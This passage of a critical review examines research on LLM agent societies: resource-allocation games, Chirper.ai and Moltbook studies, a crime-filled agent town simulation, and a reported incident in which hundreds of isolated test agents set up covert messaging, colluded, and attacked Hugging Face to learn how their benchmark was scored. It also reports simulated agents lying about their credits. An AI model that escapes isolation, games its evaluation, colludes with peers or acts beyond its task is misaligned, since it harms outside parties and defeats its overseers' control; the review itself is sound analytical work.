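P(A ≥ 5) = (21 + 7 + 1) / 128 = 29/128 ≈ 23%.

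If all seven instead follow the same coin flip, each still requests half the time, but the chance of overload rises to 50%. Agents that reason alike could therefore cause overloads without communicating or sharing a goal.

Mori and Johnson ran the game 43 times with three or four agents, using models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. The agents knew the number of players (N) and the capacity (C) and saw attendance in recent rounds, but they did not communicate or know who the others were. With four agents and a capacity of 2, agents that decided by coin flip would overload the system in 31.25% of rounds. Small models overloaded it in 53.8% of rounds and large models in 72.5%.

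Frequent requests could explain the overloads in Mori and Johnson's data more simply than their suggestion that similar reasoning synchronised the agents. Four independent agents that each request 75% of the time would overload the system in 74% of rounds. Mori and Johnson also calculated a diversity score from the correlations between agents' choices, on which three agents with uncorrelated choices would score 3. Groups with identical personality prompts scored between 2.88 and 2.98, while coin flips scored 2.80, so the agents in those groups were no more synchronised than coin flips.

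The finding that larger models do worse is also doubtful. Mori and Johnson warn that the runs differed in other ways, and their figures are hard to reconcile. With four agents and a capacity of 2, every overload involves at least three agents. At an overload rate of 72.5%, the average agent must have taken part in an overload in at least 54% of rounds. Yet 19 of the 20 agents in the large-model runs with four agents belong to a cluster whose 42 members averaged 20.6%. Even if the other 23 members never took part in an overload, those 19 could have averaged at most 46%.

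That cluster is one of the three "tribes" in the study's subtitle. Mori and Johnson pooled all 154 agents and used an algorithm to divide them into three types by behaviour.

| Type | Share of agents | Rounds with a request | Rounds in which it joined an overload | Longest wait for a unit (rounds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | 27.3% | 58.6% | 20.6% | 10.6 |
| Conservative | 24.7% | 20.0% | 18.3% | 73.5 |
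| Opportunistic | 48.1% | 84.5% | 73.7% | 35.0 |

The agents' types partly reflect their prompts. About three quarters of the agents with an optimistic or trend-following personality became opportunistic, and 58% of the risk-averse agents became conservative. In some runs, the software also reversed each decision with 15% probability. An agent that decided to request in every round would then request in 85% of rounds on average, which is almost exactly the average for opportunistic agents.

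The algorithm was set to return three clusters. It compared agents across all the runs, so two members of a "tribe" may never have played in the same game, and those that did had no way to recognise each other. A tribe here is a type of agent, just as cautious drivers are a type of driver. Its members would be a group only if they treated one another differently from other agents.

### Tribes written in code

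Johnson (2026), in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, added tribes to a similar game with seven agents. These ran on very small models, with 124 to 410 million parameters, which did nothing except continue a list of recent attendance figures such as "3,1,2,4". From each model's prediction, the software calculated the probability q that demand would stay within capacity. Each agent also had a disposition p between 0 and 1, and it requested a unit with probability

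pq + (1 − p)(1 − q).

With q = 0.7, an agent that follows its model completely (p = 1) requests 70% of the time, and one that does the opposite (p = 0) requests 30% of the time. In the more sophisticated versions, p changed during play. The most sophisticated version also had code that sorted agents with similar dispositions into tribes and moved an agent elsewhere when its loyalty fell too low. Within about 50 rounds, the population usually split into two opposing blocs of three, with one agent on its own.

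Johnson describes these tribes as forming spontaneously, but agents join and leave them by a rule written into the code. He acknowledges that it is still unknown whether agents would form such groups through interaction alone.

Johnson's main conclusion is that the ratio of capacity to population, C/N, determines whether sophistication helps. When the ratio is below about one half, the adaptive agents overload the system more often than simple agents that request at random with probability C/N, but above it they do better. He attributes this change to opposing tribes first fitting within the capacity at that point.

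The same crossover appears when agents neither form tribes nor learn. The table gives the exact chance of overload for seven independent agents under two fixed rules.

| Capacity C | C/N | Each requests with probability C/N | Each requests with probability ½ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.14 | 26% | 94% |
| 2 | 0.29 | 32% | 77% |
| 3 | 0.43 | 35% | 50% |
| 4 | 0.57 | 36% | 23% |
| 5 | 0.71 | 36% | 6% |
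| 6 | 0.86 | 34% | 1% |

Agents that flip a fair coin produce an average demand of 3.5 whatever the capacity, so they do badly when capacity is below that and well when it is above. Johnson's most sophisticated agents showed a similar pattern, overloading the system 91.5% of the time at a capacity of 1 and almost never when capacity was plentiful, where their average demand stayed between 3 and 4. The simple agents also had an advantage when resources were scarce, because their request rate was already adjusted to C/N, while the others did not know C or N. The ratio matters a great deal, but its effect can be explained without intelligence or tribes.

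With fifteen agents, the tribe code itself lowered overload by 11.9 percentage points when capacity was 40% of the population and raised it by 8.9 points when capacity was 67%. Johnson says that tribes limit the swings in demand in the first case and make them larger than necessary in the second. But wider swings could explain both results. If blocs make demand vary more around half the population, it will fall below a low capacity more often and exceed a high one more often.

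### When is a cluster a group?

Clustering methods can group agents that never interacted directly. In *TerraLingua* (2026), a simulation in which agents have limited lifespans, a detected community could include agents that never existed at the same time, as long as a chain of other interactions connected them. Communities detected on live agent platforms call for the same caution. A cluster found by any method counts as a group only if it has a boundary between insiders and outsiders.

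*Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* offers a way to measure how groups form. Between 9 and 25 agents from several model families had to agree on a leader, or on which agent to remove. In each round, every agent voted and sent its vote with a short message to two peers of its choice. The study measured how often a recipient's next vote matched the one it had received. If an agent sent its vote to a peer in ten rounds and the peer's next vote matched it six times, the score for that pair was 0.6.

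The study then compared scores within and between families, and shuffled the family labels to see what difference chance would produce. It also tested whether clusters in the network of agreement matched the families, and reported a split only if both tests gave a clear result. All 24 experiments in which agents could see family labels met this standard, even when the labels were false, while none of the 12 experiments without labels did.

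Similarity alone was therefore not enough to divide these agents. Each model found messages from its own family slightly more predictable than messages from others, which gave the agents a clue to one another's identity. Without labels, this clue had little effect on whose votes they favoured. But the study tested the unlabelled agents only for a split by model family, so it could have missed groups that formed on some other basis.

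*Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents* (Alisch, Murthy and colleagues, 2026) came closest to showing a group form among the experiments without labels. Fifty agents with different personas and no common goal could post publicly, send private messages or open shared workspaces. The researchers ran the simulation ten times from the same starting point, for about 700 simulated hours in total. In every run, agents contacted many others at first and then concentrated on a few partners. The researchers counted a pair as sustained once it had stayed in contact for seven consecutive hours.

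Many of the same pairs formed again in different runs. Pairs that appeared in at least five of the ten runs were 2.7 times as common as predicted by a null model that shuffled partners but kept each agent's number of sustained partners the same. Similar personality scores did not predict which pairs would last. But pairs whose messages in the first two hours of contact expressed similar and unusually strong emotions were 1.24 times as likely as average to last.

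This is good evidence that agents choose particular partners for reasons that carry over from one run to the next, which the café and El Farol studies could not show. But pairs recurred more than the null model predicted with only one combination of model and personas. The result also covers pairs rather than larger groups, and it doesn't show that agents treated their frequent partners better. Each message sends its recipient a notification that invites a reply, so two agents can keep talking without either preferring the other. The whole network was reportedly divided into communities about as strongly as human networks are, but sparse random networks can also score highly on that measure.

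Their method would allow a direct test. They can copy an agent with its memories and question the copy without affecting the run. An experimenter could find the clusters in the first half of a run, then copy each member and show the copy the same request for help from a fellow member and from an outsider. The fellow member and the outsider should have exchanged the same number of messages with the agent, since otherwise the agent might treat the fellow member better only because they are more familiar.

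The experimenter should then repeat the test with two strangers, one of which uses the cluster's hashtag. Any agent might respond well to a word like "#cooperation", so the experimenter should also check whether the hashtag attracts more help from the cluster that uses it than from other clusters. If it does, the cluster has become a group, because its agents are extending their preference to members they have never met.

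## Ranks and communities on agent social networks

On two public platforms, Chirper.ai and Moltbook, tens of thousands of agents have posted to one another for weeks or months. Researchers can look there for ranks and groups that wouldn't appear in a small simulation. But they can't control what the agents see, and on Moltbook they often can't tell whether a person was behind a post.

### A year on Chirper.ai

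Chirper.ai is a social network like X, except that all its users are LLM agents. Each agent usually starts with a backstory, a description of its personality that averages 192 tokens (roughly 150 words). The software then repeatedly asks the agent to choose an action, such as posting, searching for a word, replying or following another agent, and keeps a memory of the agent's actions. *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics* (Hashemi and Macy, 2026) analysed 7 million English posts by 32,000 agents from April 2023 to May 2024.

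Researchers found homophily in the network of follows. They represented the content of each agent's posts as a vector and used an algorithm to divide the network into communities. On average, agents were 1.22 times as similar to members of their own community as to randomly chosen outsiders.

Agents that follow each other may have been similar beforehand, or may have become similar because of it. Hashemi and Macy looked at the moment when one agent followed another and found that agents were 1.91 times as likely to follow agents already similar to them, so similarity came before many of the links. Search could produce this pattern even if agents don't prefer similar agents. An agent with a backstory about cats will search for "cats" and find posts by other cat lovers, and it might follow them no more readily than anyone else whose posts it reads. It would be fairer to compare the agents it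 followed with others whose posts it had read.

Hashemi and Macy also found signs that linked agents influence each other. Agents' posts gradually moved away from their backstories, and agents that stayed linked for a year became about six times as similar. This convergence also occurred among 4,805 agents without backstories, so shared backstories can't fully explain it. Hashemi and Macy say the results are consistent with social influence, but they call their study descriptive, not causal.

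Unfollowing could produce the same rise. If agents unfollow those they have little in common with, the links that last a year will connect similar agents even if no agent has changed. All posts on the platform may also have become more alike. The agents' posts became easier for a commercial AI-text detector to recognise over time, which would fit a shared style spreading or a change of underlying model. The difference between insiders and outsiders is only 22%, which also suggests a platform-wide change. If linked agents had become six times as similar while everyone else stayed the same, communities should stand out more.

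An invented example shows how to separate these effects. Suppose random pairs of agents have an average similarity of 0.15, and pairs that are about to link have 0.30. This gap of 0.15 existed before the links. Six months later, the linked pairs have reached 0.45, while pairs that started at 0.30 but never linked have reached 0.40. Similarity rose by 0.15 in the linked pairs and by 0.10 in the unlinked ones, so at most 0.05 of the rise is due to linking.

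Hashemi and Macy's predictions of agents' political leanings also suggest that the backstory still matters a great deal. A model given only the backstory scored 64.2 out of 100 on F1, a standard measure of accuracy, and adding the posts and opinions of the agent's neighbours raised the score to 69.2. The neighbours' posts would improve predictions somewhat even if they had no influence on the agent, because agents follow others like themselves.

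### Hostility, politics and a reminder

Agents that wrote toxic posts on Chirper.ai clustered together less than toxic users did in two human networks. About 31% of the agents wrote at least one post that an automated tool rated as toxic, and these agents followed each other slightly more than chance would produce. Their assortativity, which is 0 for random mixing and 1 for complete segregation, was 0.064, compared with 0.125 and 0.150 in the human networks. Counting only agents with at least four toxic posts raised it to 0.10, still below both human figures.

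Humans were the seventh most popular topic, with hashtags ranging from #KillAllHumans to #SaveHumanity. Hashemi and Macy had GPT-4o mini score posts about humans as −1, 0 or 1 and averaged the scores for each agent. Most averages were near −1 or 1, which they interpret as polarisation. But an agent with a single post about humans can only average −1, 0 or 1, so many occasional posters would produce peaks at both ends even if regular posters held mixed views.

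The political results have a similar problem. Among 1,988 agents with a clear leaning, 1,678 were liberal and 310 conservative. Their network scored 0.78 on a measure of polarisation, compared with 0.33–0.42 for people, but its political assortativity was only 0.13, compared with 0.58 for people. The uneven split may explain this. If agents followed each other at random, 74% of links would connect agents on the same side, because most agents are liberal. An assortativity of 0.13 raises that to about 77%. Most agents will have mainly liberal contacts whatever their preferences, so a measure of how one-sided their contacts are will be high.

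Hashemi and Macy also tested a simple remedy on 500 agents with a history of toxic posts. They asked each agent whether it would share one of its toxic posts again. Half of the agents also received a prompt, called Chain of Social Thought, to consider the harm the post might do. These agents were 43% less willing to share it. As Hashemi and Macy acknowledge, the test measured what agents said they would do, not what they later posted. Agents could also infer the expected answer from the added prompt.

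### How Moltbook works

Moltbook opened on 28 January 2026. It resembles Reddit, with topic communities called submolts, but agents are supposed to do all the posting, commenting and voting while people watch. Within days, posts about machine consciousness and an invented religion called Crustafarianism attracted worldwide attention. Meta confirmed on 10 March that it had bought the platform, which by then claimed about 2.8 million registered agents, according to TechRadar's *Everything you need to know about Moltbook*.

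Registrations are a poor guide to the number of independent agents. Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, cites a finding by the security company Wiz that about 17,000 human accounts operated 1.5 million of the registered agents. Most agents also soon stopped taking part. Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026), in *Form Without Function*, followed the platform from 27 January to 9 March and found that 92.7% of agents with at least five posts or comments had gone silent at least two days before the end. A minority persisted. *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (2026) reports that 13.1% of authors were active every day during a later 15-day period. The platform's activity since then, under Meta's ownership, is poorly documented.

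Most agents use OpenClaw, an open-source framework that runs on the owner's computer. The owner has the agent install Moltbook's instructions, which tell it to download a checklist called heartbeat.md at regular intervals and follow it. Zerhoudi and colleagues give the interval as 30 minutes, while Li gives it as four hours or more. Each agent can also have its own personality file. Thousands of agents with different preset identities repeatedly receive the same text from the platform, so similar behaviour among them may come from that text.

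### Unequal attention and changing leaders

Two studies of the same twelve days seem to contradict each other about rank. Price, AlMuhanna and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Let There Be Claws* that a steep hierarchy emerged almost at once, while Li, Li and Zhou (2026) conclude in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* that no lasting leaders emerged.

| | Price and colleagues | Li and colleagues |
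|---|---|---|
| Window | 28 January–8 February | Launch to 8 February |
| Posts | 20,040 | 290,251 |
| Comments | 192,410 | 1,836,711 |
| Main measure of attention | Upvotes over the whole window | Comments received on each day |
| Main result | Top 1% of accounts have 97% of upvotes | Leading accounts change from day to day |

Price and colleagues summarise inequality with the Gini coefficient,

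G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2n² x̄),

where xᵢ is the number of upvotes that account i received, n is the number of accounts and x̄ is the average. It is 0 if all accounts have the same number and approaches 1 if a single account in a large population has them all. For upvotes it was 0.992, compared with 0.926 for comments written and 0.601 for posts written. Accounts therefore differed far more in the votes they attracted than in how much they posted.

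Attention can be very unequal every day without producing a lasting leader. The invented example below has five agents and two days.

| Agent | Upvotes on day 1 | Upvotes on day 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 4 | 84 |
| B | 8 | 6 | 14 |
| C | 6 | 8 | 14 |
| D | 4 | 80 | 84 |
| E | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Gini | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.46 |

On both days, one agent has 80% of the upvotes and the Gini coefficient is 0.64, out of a maximum of 0.80 for five agents. But A falls from first place to fourth, D rises from fourth to first, and Spearman's ρ between the two days is 0, so knowing who led on day 1 would not help predict who led on day 2.

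The totals are more equal than either day's figures because a different account came top each day. If accounts posted every day, a very high Gini for totals would therefore suggest lasting leaders. But about 68% of the accounts that posted on Moltbook did so only once in the twelve days, and one popular post was enough to put an account near the top of the totals. The Gini of 0.992 could therefore reflect either a few established leaders or a few lucky posts.

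The upvote counts are also doubtful. Price and colleagues record a post with 886,840 upvotes, but the highest count in Zerhoudi and colleagues' much larger dataset is 7,858. Moltbook may have deleted some posts or corrected the counts. In its early days, one person could register almost any number of agents and presumably use them to vote. In the larger dataset, the top 1% of accounts hold 43.5% of upvotes, not 97%, and the Gini coefficient is about 0.9. Attention was still very unequal, but much less so than the first figures suggested.

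Price and colleagues also found that the earliest quarter of accounts received an average of 1,692 upvotes each, compared with 1.9 for the latest quarter. This could be cumulative advantage, in which early attention attracts more. But early accounts also had up to twelve days to collect votes, while the last arrivals had hours. Extra time could explain much of the difference in medians (21 and 1), but not the almost 900-fold difference in averages. A few accounts with suspiciously high counts could explain that difference.

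Li and colleagues measured rank with PageRank, which gives an account more weight if it receives comments from high-ranking accounts. The share of PageRank held by the top accounts fell sharply after the first days and stayed low. Part of that fall reflects the network's growth. On 28 January it had only 19 accounts, so the top ten had to hold more than half of the PageRank. By 4 February it had over 23,000 accounts.

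Li and colleagues then ranked each day's accounts by PageRank, found the largest gap between adjacent accounts and called every account above it a supernode. No day had more than nine supernodes. This method will nearly always find a small number when a few accounts are far ahead, so the count is weak evidence of how steep the hierarchy was. The relevant evidence is that the supernodes changed, but leaders cannot persist if most accounts leave within days. It would be fairer to take only accounts active on two successive days and measure how often the first day's leaders still led on the second.

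They also tested whether agents agreed on who was important, using 45 posts that asked other agents to recommend influential users or notable posts. Thirty received no comments, and only one received valid references to accounts or posts. This is weak evidence that agents had no shared view, because 59.6% of all posts in Zerhoudi and colleagues' data also received no comments. Agents that don't answer may also still recognise the best-known accounts.

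The contradiction mostly comes from measuring different kinds of attention. Upvotes were highly concentrated, but eudaemon_0, the account with the most comments in Li and colleagues' data, received 4,462, about 0.2% of the total. It also received comments from more accounts than any other in Price and colleagues' data. So at least one account stood out over the twelve days, but none received a large share of the comments.

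### Communities and modularity

The clearest community that Price and colleagues found was probably a promotional campaign. Among the 100 best-connected accounts, 14 formed a tight cluster that promoted a cryptocurrency called Nano, under names such as XNO_Advocate_Bot. They were linked because they posted in the same submolts. Their owners may well have told them to promote Nano, in which case the agents did not form the group themselves.

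Hou and Ji (2026), in *Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook*, tested whether the platform as a whole was more divided than chance would produce. They used a snapshot from the morning of 2 February, with 17,417 accounts and 161,320 links from commenters to the accounts they had answered. Their measure is modularity,

Q = (1/2m) Σᵢⱼ (Aᵢⱼ − kᵢkⱼ/2m) δ(cᵢ, cⱼ).

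Aᵢⱼ is 1 if accounts i and j are linked and 0 otherwise, kᵢ is the number of links that i has, and m is the total number of links. The last factor is 1 if both accounts belong to the same community and 0 otherwise. Q is the share of links inside communities minus the share expected if the links were shuffled while each account kept the same number of links. Suppose six accounts form two triangles with one link between them. Six of the seven links, or 86%, lie inside a triangle. The expected share after shuffling is 50%, so Q is 0.36.

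Community-finding algorithms divide even a random network into communities, so Hou and Ji also ran theirs on rewired copies of the network in which each account sent and received as many links as before. The real network had substantially higher modularity than the copies, so busy accounts alone can't explain its communities. Its communities were also more equal in size, with no giant community absorbing the rest.

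This is better evidence of communities than the counts from the café or the El Farol bar, but it does not show that members favoured one another. Agents that read the same submolt, or wake at the same time, will comment on the same posts even with no preference for their authors. The null model does not account for either cause. A stricter version would shuffle comments only among posts that appeared in the same submolt within the same hour.

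Price and colleagues found that about 70% of links in their comment network crossed between communities. Their setting produces smaller communities and therefore more crossings, but agents clearly commented outside their own community very often. The result also depends on how a link is defined. When they linked accounts that posted in the same submolt, a single community contained 7,291 of 9,999 accounts, mainly because so many posted in the general submolt.

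### Do the agents answer one another?

Moltbook had very little of the exchange usually found in human communities. Zerhoudi and colleagues analyzed 1.3 million posts and 6.7 million comments and found that 91.4% of authors whose posts received comments never joined the discussion under their own posts. In 85.6% of discussions, no comment received a reply. Agents also rarely commented on the posts of those who had commented on theirs, and only 3.3% of these links were mutual.

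Two other datasets also show little reciprocity. Price and colleagues put the mutual share at about 1%, and *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern, along with hubs, in posts from the first week. The comparison with people is less reliable. Zerhoudi and colleagues cite a human range of 22–60%, but the 22% is the share of Twitter follows that are mutual. Following someone back takes one click and lasts, while a comment has to be written each time. On Chirper.ai, 42.8% of follows were mutual, which shows how much reciprocity depends on the kind of link.

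Some discussions may also look flatter than they were because Moltbook's interface did not deliver all of the deeper replies. Zerhoudi and colleagues collected complete discussions for only 7,243 of the busiest posts. Missing replies could also hide some returning authors, but they probably can't account for a figure as high as 91.4%.

The replies often had little to do with the posts. In 64.6% of cases, an automated classifier found that the reply did not support, disagree with or rephrase the post. It found disagreement in just 0.01%. Half of the first comments arrived within 55 seconds. Zerhoudi and colleagues treat this speed as a sign of automatic responses, but any LLM agent can read and answer a post that quickly, so the lack of connection is more informative than the timing.

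To look for influence that replies might not show, Li and colleagues compared an agent's posts before and after it commented on another agent's post. The agent's writing did not move towards that post any more than towards a random one from the same day. Agents also did not shift towards the style or topics of their own most upvoted posts. By this measure, an account could attract a lot of attention on Moltbook without changing what others wrote.

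This seems to conflict with the growing similarity on Chirper.ai, but the Chirper.ai data covered a year of posts and the Moltbook data covered twelve days. The Chirper.ai study also did not rule out a platform-wide change as the cause of the similarity, and agents on the two platforms had different prompts and memories.

### What the shared instructions explain

Zerhoudi and colleagues suggest that the lack of conversation comes from Moltbook's instruction files. They recovered old versions of these files from the Internet Archive and identified six changes. Software-enforced limits, such as a maximum posting rate, changed behaviour immediately. General advice such as "upvote good posts" had little effect until the platform made it a step in the checklist. Commenting was an early step and upvoting was not, which may be why 97.3% of comments received no upvotes.

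Posts per day halved after a redesign of the checklist on 1 March. Every agent received the new version at about the same time, so there was no comparison group, and other events could have contributed. But several changes in behaviour followed changes in the files, which makes the instructions a more likely cause than the agents' social preferences. If the checklist had told agents to return to their own posts and answer the comments, reciprocity might have been far higher.

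Copied text can also make agents appear to share a culture. Li cites an early analysis in which about a third of messages were duplicates of viral templates. Agents that post the same template will look similar in any comparison of content, even if they have never interacted. Li and colleagues removed posts that appeared more than 1,000 times, but less common templates would have stayed in their data.

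### Telling people from agents

Owners can also tell an agent what to post. In Moltbook's first days, outsiders could post as any agent through a database left open to the public. Li and colleagues' claim that no humans took part in the interaction is therefore too strong. Hou and Ji more cautiously describe Moltbook as a hybrid of humans and AI.

Li, using a separate dataset, tried to distinguish autonomous posting from human influence by timing. An agent that follows its schedule should post at fairly regular intervals, while an owner who steps in should disturb the pattern. Li divided the standard deviation of the intervals between an account's posts by their mean. Intervals of 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours give 0.18, while intervals of 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 14 hours, which have the same mean, give 1.44. Li treated values below 0.5 as signs of autonomy and values above 1 as signs of human influence.

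Among 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3% appeared autonomous, 54.8% appeared human-influenced, and the rest were unclear. Li also traced six viral phenomena, including the claims of consciousness and the new religion, to the accounts that posted about them first. None came from a clearly autonomous account. Four showed signs of human influence, one came from the platform's design, and one was mixed.

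The main check on this method used an outage of about 44 hours, after which owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. Of the accounts that posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. Li concludes that human-operated accounts returned first, but an owner who reconnects an agent quickly may not be writing its posts.

The outage may also have distorted the measure. Suppose an agent posts exactly every four hours except during the 44-hour outage. After 20 intervals its score is 1.45, which would class it as human-influenced. Unless the calculation leaves out the outage, accounts active both before and after it will look irregular, and the result of the check will partly reflect how the score is calculated. The restart date is also unclear. Li places it on 3 February, but Price and colleagues count 7,899 posts on 2 February, and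 Li and colleagues count about 164,000 comments and replies that day.

Other evidence weakens the link between irregular timing and human control. Zerhoudi and colleagues found irregular timing in 99 of the 100 busiest accounts that were still active in March. Many of these accounts acted several times a second and then fell silent, a pattern that must come from scripts. Li's measures of promotional content and ownership also did not correlate with timing. Li interprets this as showing that the measures capture different kinds of human influence, but it also means that they do not confirm the classification. The 54.8% figure is therefore better read as the share of accounts with irregular timing than as the share that people controlled.

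Some conclusions are more reliable than this classification. Mutual replies are lacking in every dataset, and Li finds the same among the apparently autonomous accounts. People or scripts that post without reading replies would reduce reciprocity, but they can't explain its absence among regular accounts. The viral religion and manifestos are not usable evidence that agents formed groups on their own, because uncertainty about who started them is enough to undermine that claim.

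Inequality in commenting came largely from a few accounts. Four accounts wrote 32% of the comments in Li's data, often less than a second apart, until the platform intervened and their share fell to 0.5%. Inequality in upvotes depends less on a few accounts. When Price and colleagues removed the top 1% of accounts, the Gini coefficient fell from 0.992 to 0.786, which is still high. Nobody has recalculated it using only accounts that appear autonomous, or reanalyzed the communities and the turnover of leaders that way. These patterns describe Moltbook as a system of agents, owners and scripts, and may not describe what agents would do by themselves.

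Timing cannot establish who wrote a post, but the logs from OpenClaw, which runs on the owners' computers, could. They could show whether a scheduled check or a message from the owner came just before each post. If a few hundred owners shared these logs, researchers could test Li's method and then recalculate ranks and communities using only the posts that agents made on schedule.

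## What this means for the safety of multi-agent systems

Agents on Moltbook could do little more than post, comment and vote. Two cases from 2026 involve agents with more powerful tools. One is a simulation in which agents could commit theft and burn down buildings, and the other is a real attack on a company.

### Five simulated towns

In *Emergence World*, Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) built a town with more than 40 locations and over 120 tools for talking, publishing, voting, paying, stealing, punching and committing arson. They ran five copies of the town with ten agents each. Four towns each used a different model for all their agents, and the fifth mixed all four models. Roles, rules and starting resources were the same in all five. Each agent's energy fell steadily, and recharging it cost credits. An agent died if its energy ran out or the others voted to remove it.

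The crime counts for the single-model towns come from Donmez (2026), who reported on the study for Anadolu Agency. The other figures are from the paper.

| Town | Alive after 15 days | Crimes | Voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0 | 58 proposals, 98% of votes in favour |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 (all dead in about four days) | 183 | Few proposals |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 683 | 55–85% in favour |
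| GPT-5-mini | 0 (all dead within a week) | 2 | No votes |
| Mixed | 3 | 237 | Most votes, about 55% in favour |

Akkil and colleagues ran each configuration several times but don't say how many, and they report one run per town that they considered representative. They say the broad outcomes were consistent across runs. If so, the choice of model matters a great deal, because the single-model towns differed only in their model.

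However, every prompt in these towns listed punching and intimidating others as ways to gain influence, while also calling physical violence criminal. The "conflict mediator" had instructions to create conflict, including through physical confrontations. The results therefore describe how four inexpensive models respond to mixed messages about violence, and they may not carry over to an ordinary office system. All the authors work for Emergence AI, which sells agent systems and calls for formally verified safety layers in them, so the company has a commercial interest in the conclusion that testing individual models is not enough.

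The Claude town had no crime, but some of its agents still lied. Akkil and colleagues confirmed 18 cases there, more than in any other town, in which an agent begged for credits and claimed to have none while the ledger showed that it had some. But the count treats one lie told to five agents as five cases, and the Claude town stayed active longer than the two towns that died out.

### Did the mixed town corrupt the Claude agents?

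According to Donmez, Claude agents were peaceful among themselves but turned to "theft, coercion, and other misconduct" in the mixed town. The paper's records show that Kade, one of the two Claude agents there, made one threat and committed two thefts, all on the tenth day and all against Flora, a Gemini agent that had burned down Kade's home twice and the library twice. Kade committed no other violations in 4,122 actions, and the other Claude agent committed none.

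In the all-Claude town, Kade had no violations in 1,826 actions. If its underlying rate were the same in both towns, all three violations would still fall in the mixed town about one time in three:

(4,122 / 5,948)³ = 0.33.

Even this overstates the evidence, because the three acts belong to a single quarrel.

Akkil and colleagues call the change "normative drift", meaning that an agent's conduct partly follows the norms of the population around it. Retaliation is a simpler explanation, since nobody burned Kade's home in the all-Claude town. An experimenter could test the two explanations by adding one scripted arsonist to a town of Claude agents. If the agents retaliated just as often, provocation would be enough to explain what Kade did.

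The Grok agents changed far more, and for the better. Their violation rate fell from 4.6% of actions in their own town to 0.4% in the mixed one. Akkil and colleagues attribute this to a law-abiding majority, which is plausible because two Gemini agents committed 216 of the 237 violations and most of the other agents were peaceful. But the mixed town had only three Grok agents, and the role of conflict mediator went to a Gemini agent. A fairer comparison would be between these three and the agents that had the same roles in the Grok town. If that comparison still shows a drop, mixing models can make some agents safer.

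### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which each agent must break into a target program through a specified weakness. The agents ran separately and were supposed to have no contact. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30–40% of its tasks are impossible, and many agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat. Some found that they could leave each other messages through shared software.

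METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs what followed. Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI working with more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning. About 1,200 agents used the message board between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, mainly hoping to learn how OpenAI would score their tests. About 95% of the agents involved ran on one unreleased OpenAI model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

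Nobody had given any agent authority over another, but leaders emerged within a day. The agent that opened the board was asking for help with an impossible task. Ten hours later, an agent with the same task and a much larger remaining budget arrived, and the first agent shared its notes. The newcomer split the problem into several lines of work and sent out hundreds of assignments. METR estimates that the newcomer sent about 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active, with its share falling from around 20% at the start to about 5% by 11 July. Recipients often passed parts of their work on to others. Nine of 30 randomly sampled agents had received work that traced back to the newcomer.

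Agents with identical tasks formed teams, and others specialised in what they called "lanes". Some worked as recruiters, looking for agents with little budget left and pressing them to run experiments that could ruin their own test results. The agents also adopted words such as HOLD, VETO and "owner" to manage shared resources. When the owner of one shared file stopped responding, a teammate announced a countdown, waited for objections and took over. The owner later thanked it. Another agent gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a risky step, received no reply and went ahead.

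Leadership changed as the work changed. The first coordinator sent some assignments during the attack but did not direct it. An agent that had made a technical breakthrough became one of the attack's main coordinators. Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at once, and the eleven attack coordinators that METR's analysis ranked as most important had all stopped by then. Activity fell sharply, but because so many ordinary agents stopped too, the drop does not show that the remaining agents depended on their leaders.

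### What the incident illustrates

The incident is a clear example of leadership through proposals. In Ji and colleagues' village, a neighbour's plan might have closely matched a proposal by coincidence, but here agents took on the work they received. The incident doesn't show why this coordinator succeeded, because its access to the founder's notes, its large budget and its early start could each have been decisive.

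Agents may have joined the attack partly because it looked like the norm among their peers, but this is harder to establish. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% quickly joined. One recognised that the attack was out of scope but reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." However, the agents had similar goals and mostly used the same model, so many might have joined without seeing others do it. METR used AI to classify the apparent motives of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, and an agent could have several. Information about the scoring attracted 97 of them, while 25 had an assignment from another agent and 21 wanted to help their peers. A common interest therefore seems to have mattered more than orders or loyalty. Researchers could test the influence of peers by replaying the moment when an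 agent finds the board, with the messages edited so that its peers refuse to attack.

Some agents made sacrifices for what they called the collective. One agreed to end its run early with a very large budget left, although it believed it had already spoiled its chances and described its remaining prospects as "maybe already near zero". But another agent abandoned a risky experiment that it had itself proposed, because the experiment might have jeopardized its own task. Nobody tested whether agents would have done as much for outsiders, so the incident does not measure in-group favouritism. Training may also have contributed to the sacrifices, since one researcher told METR that the agents had learned to collaborate in certain cases.

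In the incident, the separation between the agents failed and they broke the rules of the task. It is not an example of an assigned hierarchy breaking down, because the agents had no hierarchy to begin with.

METR's account has limits too. The investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts and expect some of its errors remain. OpenAI could remove non-public information, although METR says the report marks every important removal. *The Mechanics of a Swarm* (2026) reconstructs another case of unintended coordination among agents, this one on a third-party wiki.

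### A supervisor with nothing but a title

A manager agent whose authority exists only in prompts needs an enforced permission behind it for each action that could do serious harm.

Emergence World shows how weak written rules can be. The constitution, prompts and tool descriptions prohibited theft, violence and arson, but the Gemini agents broke these rules 683 times. The software enforced other limits, such as preventing agents from voting outside the town hall. The written rules and the software limits covered different actions, so this was not a controlled comparison. A direct test would use a written ban on arson in one town and software that blocks arson without a permit in another.

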